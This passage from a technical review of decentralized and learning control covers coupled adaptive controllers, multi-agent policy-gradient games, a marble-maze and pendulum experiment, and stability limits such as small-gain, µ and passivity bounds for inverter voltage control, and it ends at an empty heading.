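A common cost is a weighted sum, and the weights determine whose errors matter most. In a power network, they set how much frequency error to allow in one area so that its neighbour can recover faster. A single operator can choose the weights, but separate owners have to agree on them, and some weights would leave one owner worse off than having no agreement.

The Nash bargaining solution, which is different from the Nash equilibrium, maximises the product of the players' gains over the outcome they would get without an agreement. In a two-player example in *Guaranteed cost structured control in infinite-horizon linear-quadratic cooperative differential games* (2026), it gave both players a lower cost than the non-cooperative equilibrium did, so both would have a reason to agree. With more players, smaller groups might do better on their own. *Cooperation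 in Conic Programming with Applications to Control, Production, and Portfolio* (2026) treats local controllers as players in a cooperative game and assigns a value to each possible coalition. Owners would need values like these to divide the gains.

Owners could also align their agents through payments. Suppose that in the constructed example each owner pays an amount equal to the squared error of the other's variable into a fund, and the owners later split the fund equally. Each then bears half of the total squared error, so each agent's best reply is (3 − 4u)/5 and the plans converge. The fund is necessary because direct payments between the owners would exactly refund each owner's own loss, and each agent would then minimise only the error of the variable it was not meant to control. Both owners would also need trusted readings of both variables. Nobody seems to have tested such a contract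 on a real plant with separately owned controllers.

### Agents without a plan to send

Rawlings and Stewart were optimistic about coordinating MPC controllers because the controllers are easy to inspect and change. Each has an explicit model and objective, and can be made cooperative by changing some numbers in its optimisation problem. A trained policy usually has neither, and it calculates only the next move. Its developer could run it forward in a simulator to produce a plan, but the plan would depend on how the simulator models the other agents. The policy's objective was the reward used in training, so giving it a common objective would normally mean retraining it with a shared reward.

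All the 2025 and 2026 results described above are for controllers that optimise with an explicit model. Nobody seems to have repeated the four-way comparison with policies that different developers trained separately. If those policies also change while in service, a plan that was accurate when an agent sent it may be wrong by the time other agents act on it.

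## What changes when the controllers keep learning?

When agents keep learning in service, a measured gain, a shared plan or a passed test is valid only until the next update. Most of the proofs behind the learning methods also no longer apply, because they cover one learner on a plant that stays the same.

### Why the plant drifts

Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes down the plant that a single learner faces. With two agents, the probability that the plant moves from state s to state s′ when agent 1 takes action a₁ is

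P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) · π₂(a₂ | s),

where the sum runs over all actions a₂ of agent 2. P describes the physical plant and does not change. π₂ is the policy of agent 2, written as the probability of each action in state s. Every time agent 2 updates π₂, P₁ changes too, although nobody has touched the plant.

The hidden loop can make this drift severe. In the textbook plant with one gain of 2, if controller 2 gradually learns to act more strongly, agent 1's actuator first loses most of its effect and then works in reverse. Many learning methods also save time by retraining on stored trials, but those trials describe how the plant behaved before controller 2 changed.

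Yamaguchi trained agents on square grids 8 to 32 cells wide, where every agent had to reach the same goal. On small, sparse grids they learned to arrive together. With 18 agents on a grid 24 cells wide, the group's success rose and collapsed repeatedly during training, and on crowded grids the group almost never succeeded. Yamaguchi attributes the repeated collapses to drift in P₁. This is suggestive, but all the agents shared one neural network and one store of trials, unlike separately built agents, and crowding makes the task harder even without drift.

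### Unstable however weak the coupling

Control engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s with adaptive controllers, which follow a formula chosen by an engineer but adjust its settings from measurements while they run. Ioannou (1986), in *Decentralized adaptive control of interconnected systems*, showed that when each part of a plant has its own adaptive controller, the whole plant can become unstable no matter how weak the links between the parts are. With fixed controllers, by contrast, loops that are stable alone always stay stable together if the links are weak enough.

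A constructed example, much simpler than the systems in Ioannou's paper, shows how learning removes that margin. A controller holds the level in a tank. Let y be the distance of the level from its target in centimetres, and k the strength of the controller, which corrects a fraction k of the error every minute. A neighbouring controller has opened a valve that adds c centimetres a minute, so

y(next) = y − k·y + c.

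For any fixed k between 0 and 2, the level settles at c/k above the target. Now let the controller adjust its own strength by a rule that treats every error as a sign that k is too low:

k(next) = k + 0.1·y².

When the controller runs alone (c = 0), the rule works well. If the error starts at 1 cm and k at 0.5, the error vanishes within minutes and k stops at about 0.63. If the neighbour then adds 0.1 cm a minute, some error always remains, so k keeps rising and passes 2 after about 2,600 minutes, or just under two days. Each correction then overshoots by more than the error it corrects, so the swings grow, and the larger errors raise k further.

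Weakening the coupling delays the drift but doesn't prevent it. With a tenth of the push, the drift takes a hundred times as long, about six months, so a month-long acceptance test would find nothing wrong.

The rule fails because it treats the neighbour's influence as part of its own plant's behaviour. A proportional controller always leaves some error under a permanent push, so no strength can remove it, but the rule cannot represent a neighbour. The example assumes a constant push for simplicity. If the link ran both ways, the swings would reach the neighbour's tank, and a similar rule there would raise its strength as well. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe this kind of slow drift as an instability that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed settings.

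### Adaptation rules that stop the drift

Changes to the adaptation rule can prevent the runaway. The table applies three of them to the tank.

| Rule for the strength k | Where k ends up with a push of 0.1 cm | Largest steady push it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Original | runs away | none |
| Leak: k also loses 0.1% of its value every minute | 1.0 | about 0.28 cm |
| Dead zone: no change while the error is below 0.1 cm | 1.0 | about 0.2 cm |
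| Projection: k may never exceed 1.5 | 1.5 | any |

The leak weakens the controller in quiet periods, and after 3,000 minutes without errors k has fallen to 5% of its earlier value. The dead zone allows a permanent error. Projection is the most reliable of the three here, but someone has to know in advance which strengths are safe. In a coupled plant, that depends on the other loops, as the next section discusses.

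Actual schemes combine such techniques. Praly and Trulsson (1986), in *Decentralized indirect adaptive control*, credit Ioannou and Kokotovic with introducing the leak, under the name σ-modification, and proving that it keeps signals bounded for a limited range of starting conditions. That proof covers only plants whose actuators act directly on the rate of change of the controlled variables, as a heater does on temperature. Ioannou's 1986 paper extends the guarantees to actuators that act on the second derivative, as a motor's force does on position. Under its conditions, the errors shrink exponentially to within some bound, and they converge to zero if there is no coupling or disturbance.

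Praly and Trulsson studied controllers that sample their plant at intervals. Each controller estimates a model of its own part of the plant, ignoring the other parts, and computes its settings from that model. It evaluates the model by the prediction error relative to the size of the signals, and they point out that it may only be able to reduce this relative error by making the signals grow without limit. Their version uses projection, which keeps the estimated model within a set distance of an initial guess. It also uses normalisation, which divides each error by a running measure of recent signal size, so that a burst of large signals cannot cause a very large update. Normalisation alone would not protect the tank, because its drift consists of tiny steps.

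They prove that all signals then stay bounded if the coupling is weak enough, but they give no figure for how weak it must be. Slower adaptation reduces the error that the coupling causes, but it also slows learning. Large temporary errors can still recur, because the proof only ensures that each controller returns to good behaviour at regular intervals.

According to Praly and Trulsson, Gavel and Siljak found in 1985 that unmodified adaptive controllers stay stable if all the coupling enters where the local actuator can cancel it. In Gavel and Siljak's later *Decentralized Adaptive Control* (1988), the controllers do not know how strong the coupling is, and their own strengths rise automatically until the plant is stable, provided its structure meets certain conditions. This is harmless in a plant that tolerates any controller strength. The tank does not, because its controller acts only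 once a minute, and neither do most real plants, because they have some delay.

### What the controllers need to know about each other

Later schemes differ in how much information the controllers must share. *Decentralized indirect adaptive control of interconnected systems* (1991) normalises with the outputs of every part of the plant, so the controllers must exchange measurements. *Decentralized Model Reference Adaptive Control Without Restriction on Subsystem Relative Degrees* (Wen and Soh, 1999) proves stability with projection and a simpler normalisation that needs no exchange. It also lifts the restriction on how directly the actuators must affect the outputs. Under this scheme, the tracking error is small on average but may be large at times.

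An intermediate form of sharing needs little communication, because each controller knows the others' targets but not their measurements. *Decentralized Control and Decentralized Adaptive Control* (Narendra, 2006), a report for the US defence research agency DARPA, shows that for a broad class of plants this is enough, in theory, for all errors to go to zero. Each controller computes its corrections as if its neighbours were already on target.

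In simulations, even modest uncertainty about the plant led to large errors when some variables started far from their targets. Narendra therefore let the controllers occasionally exchange real measurements, and proved that the plant stays stable no matter when they do so. A few exchanges at critical moments performed about as well as constant communication. This suits separate owners, because a target is easier to disclose than a model or a cost function. Hovakimyan, Lavretsky and colleagues use the same idea in *Coordinated Decentralized Adaptive Output Feedback Control of Interconnected Systems*. Each of their controllers has a neural network that learns to cancel part of the coupling, and they prove that the errors stay bounded.

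Neural networks add another problem because they are accurate only in the region where they have learned. Panagi and Polycarpou give each controller a network with a dead zone in its update rule, and a separate safety controller that takes over outside that region and steers the plant back into it. They prove stability and illustrate it with a simple simulation.

### Two learners that never settle

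These results concern adaptive controllers that try to follow a target. An agent trained by reinforcement learning instead minimises a cost, often by policy gradient. This method estimates how the cost changes with each setting of the policy, then moves every setting a little in the direction that lowers the cost. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, examined what happens when several agents do this on one plant. Multi-agent learning had recently succeeded in games such as StarCraft II, but there was little theory to explain when it would work.

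The plant is about the simplest possible, with a next state that is a linear function of the current state and every agent's action. Each agent i uses a linear policy, uᵢ = −Kᵢ·z, where z is the state and Kᵢ is a table of numbers to learn. Each agent's cost is a weighted sum of the squares of the states and of its own actions, with weights specific to that agent. If all agents but one keep their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces a standard single-controller problem, and earlier work had proved that policy gradient finds the optimum for that problem.

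The guarantee no longer holds when all the agents learn at once. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that the policies can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, and that some equilibria are saddle points, which attract the policies from some directions and repel them in others. Agents that start at random near a saddle point will miss it with probability one, however small their learning steps are. If every equilibrium is a saddle point, their policies will not settle.

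The plant from the section on pairing, G = [1, 2; 2, 1], has such a saddle point. Let both targets be 1, and let each agent reduce its own squared error by a gradient step at every update. Agent 1 then changes u₁ by −0.1·(y₁ − 1), and agent 2 changes u₂ by −0.1·(y₂ − 1). The equilibrium is again at u₁ = u₂ = 1/3. Each update shrinks the sum of the two deviations from equilibrium to 0.7 of its size but makes the difference between them 10% larger. A difference of 0.01 passes 1 after 49 updates. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it.

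Two controllers with integral action would make the same updates and fail for the same reason, a pairing with a negative relative gain. If the agents swap actuators, both the sum and the difference shrink. In this small case at least, the old pairing rule also applies to agents that learn by gradient steps.

Mazumdar and colleagues tested how common saddle points are in their setting by generating 1,000 random plants for each choice of the cost weights and of the second agent's effect on the plant. Each plant had two agents and a state of two numbers. Depending on the choice, between 0% and 25% of the plants had an equilibrium that policy gradient would miss. The exact shares deserve some caution, because the paper reports at least 5% for every setting in one series and none in another, although the two series seem to share a setting. In two of these plants, they started the learning process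 close to the equilibrium, and the policies moved away and ended up repeating a cycle. Averaging the policies over the cycle did not give the equilibrium either.

The agents in these two plants had different objectives. One weighted the second state variable a hundred times as heavily as the first, and the other weighted the first about seven times as heavily as the second. Two owners with different priorities could easily choose objectives that differ this much. The cycles are a milder failure than the runaway in the tank, because the costs stay finite and so the plant stays stable under each policy in the cycle. But the controllers keep changing, so an engineer who tested the plant on Monday would find different controllers running on Friday.

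### Guarantees that assume a stable start

More recent results recover guarantees by separating stability from learning. In *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (Barakat, Lazarsfeld and colleagues, 2025), every agent has a fixed controller that already keeps the plant stable. Each agent learns only a correction of limited size, based on recent disturbances. The disturbances can be arbitrary as long as they are bounded, and the costs may change over time.

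The guarantee is about regret, an agent's total loss minus what the best fixed policy of a given type, chosen in hindsight, would have lost. Over T time steps with N agents, each agent's regret grows roughly as N²·√T. If the plant runs four times as long, total regret doubles, so average regret per step halves. If an agent can also observe the combined effect of the others' actions, its regret grows as about N·√T.

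Low regret doesn't mean that the agents do well as a group or that their policies settle, because the comparison in hindsight holds the other agents' moves fixed, although in reality those agents would have reacted. Barakat and colleagues guarantee either only when all agents share the same cost, which is also the arrangement that made exchanging plans work. Each agent also has to know the plant's dynamics and see its full state. Most importantly, somebody has to supply the stabilising controllers, so the theory assumes that the pairing problem has already been solved.

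Wallace and Si (2023), in *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar assumption to train a separate controller for each loop. They simulate a hypersonic aircraft with one loop for speed and one for the angle of its flight path. Each loop starts with a controller that stabilises it. The method records data under these initial controllers, with deliberate test signals added, then uses the same recording to improve each controller over several rounds of calculation. The controllers don't change during recording, so the data stay valid. Wallace and Si prove that the calculation converges and that the resulting controllers are stable. However, each loop needs the other's readings and actions, and a model of how the other affects it.

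### A marble maze with a pendulum on top

Experiments on real hardware with separately trained policies are rare. *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems* (Truong, Nguyen and Doan, 2026) describes a small one. Two motors tilt a board of about 26 by 23 centimetres to roll a marble through a maze with holes in it. A rotating arm bolted to the middle of the board has to swing its hinged pole up and balance it. The arm's movements shake the board and the marble, and every tilt of the board disturbs the pole.

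The maze policy, which tilts the board, and the pendulum policy, which drives the arm, were trained very differently. The pendulum policy learned entirely in simulation, and its developers froze it before installing it. The simulation replaced the maze policy with a generator that tilted the board at random in both directions, by up to 15 degrees. Training started with a single tilt axis and moved on to faster and more complex motion. The developers also varied friction, motor strength, sensor noise and delay around values measured on the real device. The pendulum policy reads the board's tilt from a sensor, so it can respond to the maze policy's effect without any information about that policy.

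For each condition, the table gives the percentage of 500 simulated runs with the frozen policy in which the pole was still balanced near the end.

| Board movement | 5 ms delay | 10 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Still | 98.6 | 97.4 |
| Both axes, up to 30° per second | 95.8 | 85.6 |
| Both axes, up to 45° per second | 92.0 | 81.6 |
| Both axes, up to 60° per second | 85.8 | 71.8 |

The real delay is about 5 ms, so the first column applies to the hardware. Tilting along one axis alone made almost no difference at that delay. On the real board, the pole stayed within 10 degrees of upright about 99.5% of the time, whether or not the board moved, but the share of time within 2 degrees fell from 61.5% to 47.5% when it did. The real board never turned faster than about 33° per second, roughly half the hardest speed in simulation. Truong and colleagues compare the 99.5% with the simulated success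 rates, but it measures time near upright, not completed runs, and the angle is relative to the tilting board, not true vertical.

The maze policy learned on the real board using DreamerV3, a method that learns a model of the plant from experience and then trains the policy inside that model. After the policy had attempted the maze 9,741 times, the experimenters switched on the pendulum and let training continue.

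| Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Last 300 before the pendulum started | 56.0% |
| First 69 with the pendulum running | 34.8% |
| Next 58 | 62.1% |

The success rate over the most recent 25 attempts fell as low as about 4%, or one success in 25. Most failures came right after the start of an attempt. The device that returns the marble releases it with some speed and spin, and the shaking could carry it into a hole before the policy had it under control. During the dip, the median attempt lasted 0.7 seconds, compared with 23.7 seconds just before the pendulum started. The first 69 attempts took about 51 minutes.

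The drop is too large to be chance, but the improvement over the original level is not established. Successes went from 168 in 300 attempts to 36 in 58, and that six-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about seven points. Truong and colleagues also calculate that adapting was about 140 times faster than learning the maze (9,741 divided by 69). That compares two different tasks, because the policy already knew the route when it adapted.

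The experimenters did only one run and did not compare it with one in which they froze the maze policy when the pendulum started. That comparison would show how much of the recovery came from learning. The policy can also take pendulum readings as optional inputs once the pendulum is running. If the experimenters used these inputs, the policy was not adapting purely through the physical link. They leave open whether the recovery reflects genuine adaptation.

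Only the maze policy was learning. Its plant changed abruptly when the pendulum started, then stayed the same apart from the marble's randomness. Single-learner guarantees assume such a plant, so a capable learning method would be expected to recover. The experiment is good evidence that a learner can adapt within an hour to a new neighbour whose policy is frozen. It doesn't show whether two policies that both kept learning would settle or cycle as in the games of Mazumdar and colleagues. It also provides little evidence about strong coupling, because the board barely affected the pendulum. The rig would be well suited to testing two learners, which would only require the pendulum policy to keep learning too.

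### Freezing, taking turns or randomising

Freezing every policy before deployment removes the drift and keeps joint tests valid, although the agents can still clash. However, valves wear and feedstock changes, so a frozen policy gradually performs worse, and owners will eventually want to update it.

Updating one agent at a time gives each learner a fixed plant while it learns, so the single-learner guarantee applies to each turn, but not to the sequence of turns. Two agents that each train to completion make the same moves as the best replies in the section on exchanging plans, so they settle only if the relative gain is above 0.5. Agents that move only part of the way to their best reply at each turn can also settle when the relative gain is between 0 and 0.5. No schedule of this kind makes the agents settle when the relative gain is negative.

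Taking turns also makes each agent depend on the others. An agent that learns while its neighbour is running may learn the wrong sign, as in the earlier section on pairing, and then fail when the neighbour stops. Someone has to enforce the turns, which is simple for one operator, but different owners would need to agree on a schedule.

Training an agent against randomised behaviour of the other controllers, as with the pendulum, makes the calendar unnecessary. The agent never sees its real neighbour, so it cannot come to depend on one particular version of it. It performs somewhat worse, because a policy that has to handle many neighbours is not the best for any one of them. It is also protected only within the range of behaviour that the developers chose. The pendulum's margin was comfortable partly because the developers knew how far the board could tilt, but they would have to guess for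 a neighbour in another company's plant. Random tilts also do not respond to the pendulum, so this training covers a neighbour's disturbances but not the hidden loop. A better simulation would include neighbours that react with varying strength and sometimes switch off.

The approaches work best together. Developers can train each agent against a wide range of reacting neighbours and freeze it for commissioning. If the agent has to learn later, it can start from a controller that keeps the plant stable, adjust only a limited correction, and ignore errors too small to distinguish from a neighbour's influence. For updates, Wallace and Si's approach suggests recording data while every policy stays fixed, computing the improvement offline, and installing it in one step. The neighbours then face a single abrupt change instead of continuous drift. On the maze board, one such change caused about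 an hour of poor performance, so the owner of a neighbouring controller would want to know the date in advance.

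## What limits on each controller keep the whole system stable?

Retuning, merging, exchanging plans and taking turns all require someone who can see or command more than one controller. Owners who share nothing with each other would prefer a limit that an inspector can check on one controller alone. Such limits exist, and some apply to neural networks. But nearly all of them depend on a number that describes the rest of the plant, so an approval is no longer valid when that number changes.

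### Two inverters on one power line

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels or a battery into alternating current for the grid. It can also supply or absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing net work. Supplying it raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Many inverters are therefore set to absorb reactive power in proportion to the excess voltage.

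In a constructed example, two inverters sit close together on one line. One unit of reactive power changes the voltage at the inverter's own connection by 0.5% and at the other's by 0.4%, so the matrix of sensitivities is

X = [0.5, 0.4; 0.4, 0.5].

Sunshine has pushed the voltage at both inverters 1% too high. At every step, each inverter absorbs k more units for each 1% of error in its own voltage, where k is the slope of its rule. If only one inverter runs, its next error is 1 − 0.5k times the present one, which settles without overshooting for k below 2. If both run, each also changes the other's voltage. The next error is then 1 − 0.9k times the present one, which settles without overshooting only for k below 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The table uses a slope of 1.5.

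| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with one inverter (%) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Error with both (%) | 1.00 | −0.35 | 1.47 | −0.99 | 2.33 | −2.15 |

On a real line the swings would stop growing when the inverters reached their maximum power, but they would not stop.

If N inverters connect at a single point with a sensitivity of 0.5, the limit on each inverter's slope is 2/N. One inverter with a slope of 0.5 is far below this limit, and a group of three still settles. Adding a fourth puts the group exactly at the limit, and its swings never die out, even though the first three inverters have not changed since they were inspected.

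The limit is also a budget that the owners share. With unequal slopes k₁ and k₂, the pair is stable when both are below 2 and

1 − 0.5·(k₁ + k₂) + 0.09·k₁·k₂ > 0.

If the first owner has set a slope of 1.9, which was fine for an inverter alone, the second owner can use no more than about 0.15.

Chehade and Zhu (2025), in *NEO-Grid*, describe the rule that the grid-connection standard IEEE 1547 prescribes for inverters. Each follows a curve with a flat stretch around the target voltage and a ramp on either side, and the ramp up to full reactive power must span at least 2% of the nominal voltage. That caps the slope of each device, whatever the number of devices on the line. Chehade and Zhu therefore add a limit that depends on the network. Each slope has to stay a little below one divided by the sum of that inverter's row in X, which gives 1.11 for the pair and 2/N for the group. (Their printed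 formula adds up only directly connected points, but the guarantee needs the whole row.)

### Limiting how strongly a controller responds

The small-gain condition generalises the example. Take the size of a signal to be the square root of the sum of its squares over time. The energy gain of a device is the largest factor by which it can enlarge any signal. Suppose the controllers have energy gain a, the network has energy gain b, and a disturbance of size d enters the loop. A signal of size e goes once round and comes back no larger than a·b·e, so

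e ≤ d + a·b·e, and therefore e ≤ d / (1 − a·b) if a·b is below 1.

Every disturbance then causes a response of limited size. The pair's network has a gain of 0.9, reached when both inverters push the same way, so the condition again requires a slope below 1.11.

This argument doesn't require the controller to be linear, so it also covers neural networks. For a policy without memory, we only need a bound L on its slope, meaning that a change of 1 in the readings never changes the output by more than L. Multiplying the largest amplification of each layer gives a valid L, though often one that is much too high. L must cover the steepest part of the policy even if the plant rarely goes there, so a policy with a slope of 0.5 almost everywhere and 5 in one narrow region must meet the stability limit with L = 5.

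A policy with memory needs a bound on the energy gain itself. A controller with integral action has no such bound, because a small lasting error makes its output grow without limit. An integral controller analyzed on its own can therefore never satisfy the small-gain condition.

The condition also treats all the controllers as one block that might respond to any reading with any actuator. *Network Effects on Robustness of Dynamic Systems* (2019) explains that the condition is still sufficient when the controllers are separate blocks, but is stricter than necessary. In the plant with a one-way effect from the section on measuring interaction, the coupling has a gain of 2 but doesn't threaten stability, because it creates no loop for a signal to travel round. Control theorists introduced the structured singular value, written µ, to take the separation between blocks into account.

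### From the size of the coupling to a limit on each loop

Grosdidier and Morari applied µ to separate controllers in 1986. In the version in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, the plant and each loop on its own must be stable. G̃ is the gain matrix with everything off the diagonal set to zero, and

E = (G − G̃)·G̃⁻¹

is the coupling relative to each loop's own gain. Run loop i alone, move its target up and down in a steady wave, and let tᵢ be the height of the wave in the variable divided by the height of the wave in the target. The whole plant is stable if, at every frequency and in every loop,

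tᵢ < 1/µ(E).

If each loop contains an unknown gain, µ is one divided by the smallest size at which these gains could return a signal through the coupling at full strength. For two loops, µ(E) = √|g₁₂·g₂₁/(g₁₁·g₂₂)| = √|1 − 1/λ|, where λ is the relative gain.

For the inverters, µ is 0.8, so each loop's peak has to stay below 1.25. The peak of one inverter alone is 0.5·k/(1 − 0.5·k), which reaches 1.25 at k = 1.11. The bound is exact here because the inverters are identical and their effects add up in the worst possible way.

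Unlike the small-gain condition, the bound can allow integral action because it applies to the closed loop rather than the controller. At steady state, integral action makes tᵢ equal to 1, so µ must be below 1. For two loops, this requires a relative gain above 0.5, the same threshold as for controllers that take turns or exchange plans.

In the book's example of a three-loop plant, µ = 0.92, so each loop may have a peak of up to about 1.09, which allows integral action. An older test by Rosenbrock, which compares each loop's own gain with the sum of the others in its row or column, limits the second loop's peak to at most 0.67, which no loop with integral action can meet.

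The measure also detects cases that the relative gain misses. In one four-loop plant, every paired relative gain is exactly 1, but µ is 3.26. Four controllers that each give the same smooth response alone can be unstable together on such a plant. In a three-loop plant, one pairing has relative gains of 1 and µ = 8.84, and another has relative gains of 5 and µ = 1.25. Both fail the bound, but the second performed much better in tests by Hovd and Skogestad, with a time constant of 220 compared with 1,160 for the first.

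Grosdidier wanted engineers to be able to tune each controller without regard to the others, and wanted the plant to survive the failure of any number of loops, provided that someone notices and switches the failed controllers to manual. According to the thesis, the bound guarantees stability but not performance, and responses can be "very badly behaved". In the book's example, actuator 1 moves variable 2 five times as strongly as variable 1, while actuator 2 has no effect on variable 1. Here µ is zero, so any two stable loops satisfy the bound. Yet if the loops are equally fast, a wave in the target for variable 1 can cause a wave about 2.5 times as high in variable 2. *Robust performance of decentralized control systems by independent designs* (Skogestad and Morari, 1989) extended the method with bounds on each loop that also guarantee a set accuracy when the model is somewhat wrong.

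The 1986 bound does not directly cover a neural network, because a nonlinear policy can turn a steady wave into one of a different shape, which leaves tᵢ undefined. A weaker version holds. It replaces the peak with the energy gain of the loop that the policy forms with its own part of the plant, and uses one fixed weighting of the loops for all frequencies.

### Limiting the direction instead

A device is passive if it can never give back more energy than it has received, apart from what it had stored at the start. Energy here means the product of the device's input and output, summed over time. If the input is a current and the output a voltage, this sum is the electrical energy that has gone into the device. A resistor is passive, and so is an integral controller with the right sign. Passivity does not limit how strongly a controller responds.

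When two passive devices form a feedback loop, each absorbs the energy the other releases, so their total stored energy cannot rise. If at least one of them also dissipates energy, the oscillations die out. This holds for any number of devices, so a passive controller could keep its approval when others join, as long as they are passive too.

The plant has to be passive as well. The constructed plant from the section on pairing, G = [1, 2; 2, 1], is not passive, because the products of input and output add up to −2 when u₁ rises by 1 and u₂ falls by 1, the direction in which the two integral controllers diverged. This sum is never negative for the inverters' matrix X, or for the sensitivity matrix of any power line that branches like a tree, in the usual linear model.

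A neural network controller without memory must be monotone, meaning its output never moves in the wrong direction when its input changes. For example, an inverter's reactive power must never rise when its voltage rises.

The two inverters in the table were monotone and still went unstable, because each one acts on a reading that is a step old. Delay and sampling both destroy passivity. A remedy is to let each inverter move only a fraction ε of the way to the output that its rule asks for. For N inverters at the single point, the errors then die out if

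ε·(1 + 0.5·N·k) < 2.

If each inverter moves only a tenth of the way to its target at each step (ε = 0.1), twelve inverters with a slope of 3 settle, but a thirteenth makes the group unstable. At that slope, even a single inverter is unstable if it moves all the way at once. Moving gradually therefore allows more inverters, but there is still a limit.

Gradual adjustment also allows better control. With ε = 1, the loop gain must stay below 1, so the inverters can remove at most half of a lasting voltage error that affects them all equally. The twelve inverters that adjust gradually remove about 95% of it.

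### Learned voltage controllers with stability built in

From 2022, Shi, Qu and colleagues; Cui, Li and Zhang; and several other groups trained neural networks that set reactive power from the local voltage alone and are monotone by construction. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the monotonicity requirement so that inverters can also use one another's readings. It requires only that the change in output times the change in voltage, summed over all inverters, is never positive, so one inverter's product can be positive if the others offset it.

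The design of the networks ensures that the condition holds. The inverters are divided into groups whose members can all communicate with one another, and an inverter may belong to several groups. Each group has a neural network whose output is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of its members' voltages. Each inverter's target output is the negative of that function's slope with respect to its own voltage. The slopes of a convex function always satisfy the condition, so training can change the weights freely without violating it.

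Each inverter then moves a fraction ε of the way towards its target output. Yuan and colleagues prove that the grid settles from any starting point, in the linear model, if

ε < 2 / (1 + L²·‖X‖²) and ε is below 1,

where L bounds the slope of all the policies together and ‖X‖ is the gain of the network.

The test system was a model of the microgrid at the University of California, San Diego, with 49 connection points, 13 of which have solar generators that can adjust reactive power. The policies learned to copy a central optimiser's solutions on 22 days of campus data from February 2020. The test used data from 29 February with added noise and a simulator with the full nonlinear power equations. The cost functions penalise voltage errors and power losses.

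| Controllers | Voltage cost | Total cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.06 | 2.38 | – |
| No communication | 0.61 | 0.77 | 67.5% |
| Five small groups | 0.60 | 0.76 | 68.1% |
| Two large groups | 0.56 | 0.72 | 69.6% |
| Full communication | 0.53 | 0.70 | 70.6% |
| Central optimiser | 0.19 | 0.46 | 80.8% |

Most of the gain comes from the local policies, and full communication lowers their total cost by another 9%, to about 50% above the optimiser's. Yuan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to missing readings from the 35 uncontrolled points and partly to the stability condition, which stops the policies from copying the optimiser exactly. With measurement errors of 1%, the largest allowed in power systems, costs rise by less than half a percent.

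This test did not compare the policies with unconstrained ones. Yuan and colleagues cite their earlier work as evidence that learned controllers without the constraint can easily destabilise the grid, especially when voltages are far from normal. They used ε = 0.1 but do not report the slope of the trained policies, so it is unclear whether the step met the theorem's limit.

Their theory also leaves out the step that caps each output at the inverter's maximum. The omission is harmless for a local policy, because a falling curve with flattened ends still never rises. It can matter when inverters rely on one another, because an inverter at its maximum can no longer compensate for its neighbour.

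### Inverters that keep learning inside a limit

A limit can also protect controllers that learn while operating. *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (Dong and Cui, 2026) describes inverters that each change their reactive power at every step by a slope times the voltage error, and occasionally adjust that slope. Each inverter holds its slope fixed while recording its own voltage, then calculates how changing the slope would affect a cost for the whole network. It needs no communication because, in the linear model, the influence between any two points is the same in both directions, so its effect on the other inverters shows up in its own voltage readings.

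After each calculation, the inverter clips its slope to a fixed interval. Dong and Cui prove that if every combination of slopes in these intervals is stable, the voltage errors stay bounded while all the inverters learn at once. This is the same projection that kept the water tank stable in the previous section, but here a formula gives the safe range. In simulations of 30 days on a standard test network with 33 connection points, learning cut the mean daily cost from 1.035 to 0.614 and the time with voltages outside the permitted band from 20.8 minutes a day to 0.9.

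Dong and Cui describe the method as model-free, which is true of the learning but not of the interval, because the condition on the interval contains X. With equal slopes, this rule is stable up to a slope of 2.22 for the pair of inverters, compared with 4 for one alone. For N inverters at a single point, the limit is 4/N. An inverter that learns within an interval chosen for three neighbours would not detect that it now has six, and that the interval may therefore be too wide.

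### Networks that members join and leave

*Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (Saccani, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate, October 2026) addresses that problem. It starts from a network that ordinary controllers already keep stable, even after permitted changes in membership, and adds neural networks to improve its performance.

Each unit has a model of its own part of the network. It subtracts the model's prediction from the measurement and passes only the difference to its neural network. If the model is exact, the difference contains disturbances but no trace of the neural network's own actions. No feedback loop runs through the neural networks, so they cannot destabilise the plant as long as their energy gain is finite. If the model is wrong, some feedback returns, and a small-gain condition limits it:

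(gain of the model error) · (gain of the plant + 1) · (gain of the neural networks) < 1.

The neural networks also exchange signals with their neighbours, so the last gain is a property of the whole group. Saccani and colleagues divide it into a limit for each unit and build the networks so that every setting of the weights respects that limit. The controller is therefore safe whenever training stops. When a unit joins or leaves, only units whose connections have changed must recalculate their limits, and no network has to be retrained.

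If the whole group may have a gain of 1, the largest limit that all units can share is 1/√(d·(1 + d)), where d is the largest number of neighbours that any unit exchanges signals with. The limit is 0.289 with three neighbours and 0.095 with ten. It doesn't depend on the total number of units, so adding units to the network doesn't tighten it unless d increases. For the example with three neighbours, a calculation that uses the whole network at once gives a only slightly higher limit of 0.295.

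They simulated a small direct-current grid in which five generating units run, a sixth joins after 4 seconds, a load rises at 8 seconds, and the third unit leaves at 12 seconds. Compared with the ordinary controllers alone, the neural networks cut the peak voltage error after the three events by 60%, 59% and 56%. The accumulated squared error fell by only 15% after the sixth unit joined, but by 76% and 72% after the other two events. The left side of the small-gain condition was 0.0085, far below 1. (This fits the gain of 25 that they used for the neural networks, not the 10 printed beside it.)

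However, Saccani and colleagues had trained all six units together, centrally, on several arrangements that included the newcomer, the sixth unit. The performance figures may depend on this joint training, but the guarantee does not. It depends on the ordinary controllers and on some procedure that admits or refuses new members. In this grid, those controllers rely on passivity, which also sets a condition on customers' loads. A device that draws constant power takes more current when the voltage falls, whereas a resistor takes less, and each unit's ordinary load has to outweigh this effect.

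### What the limits cost

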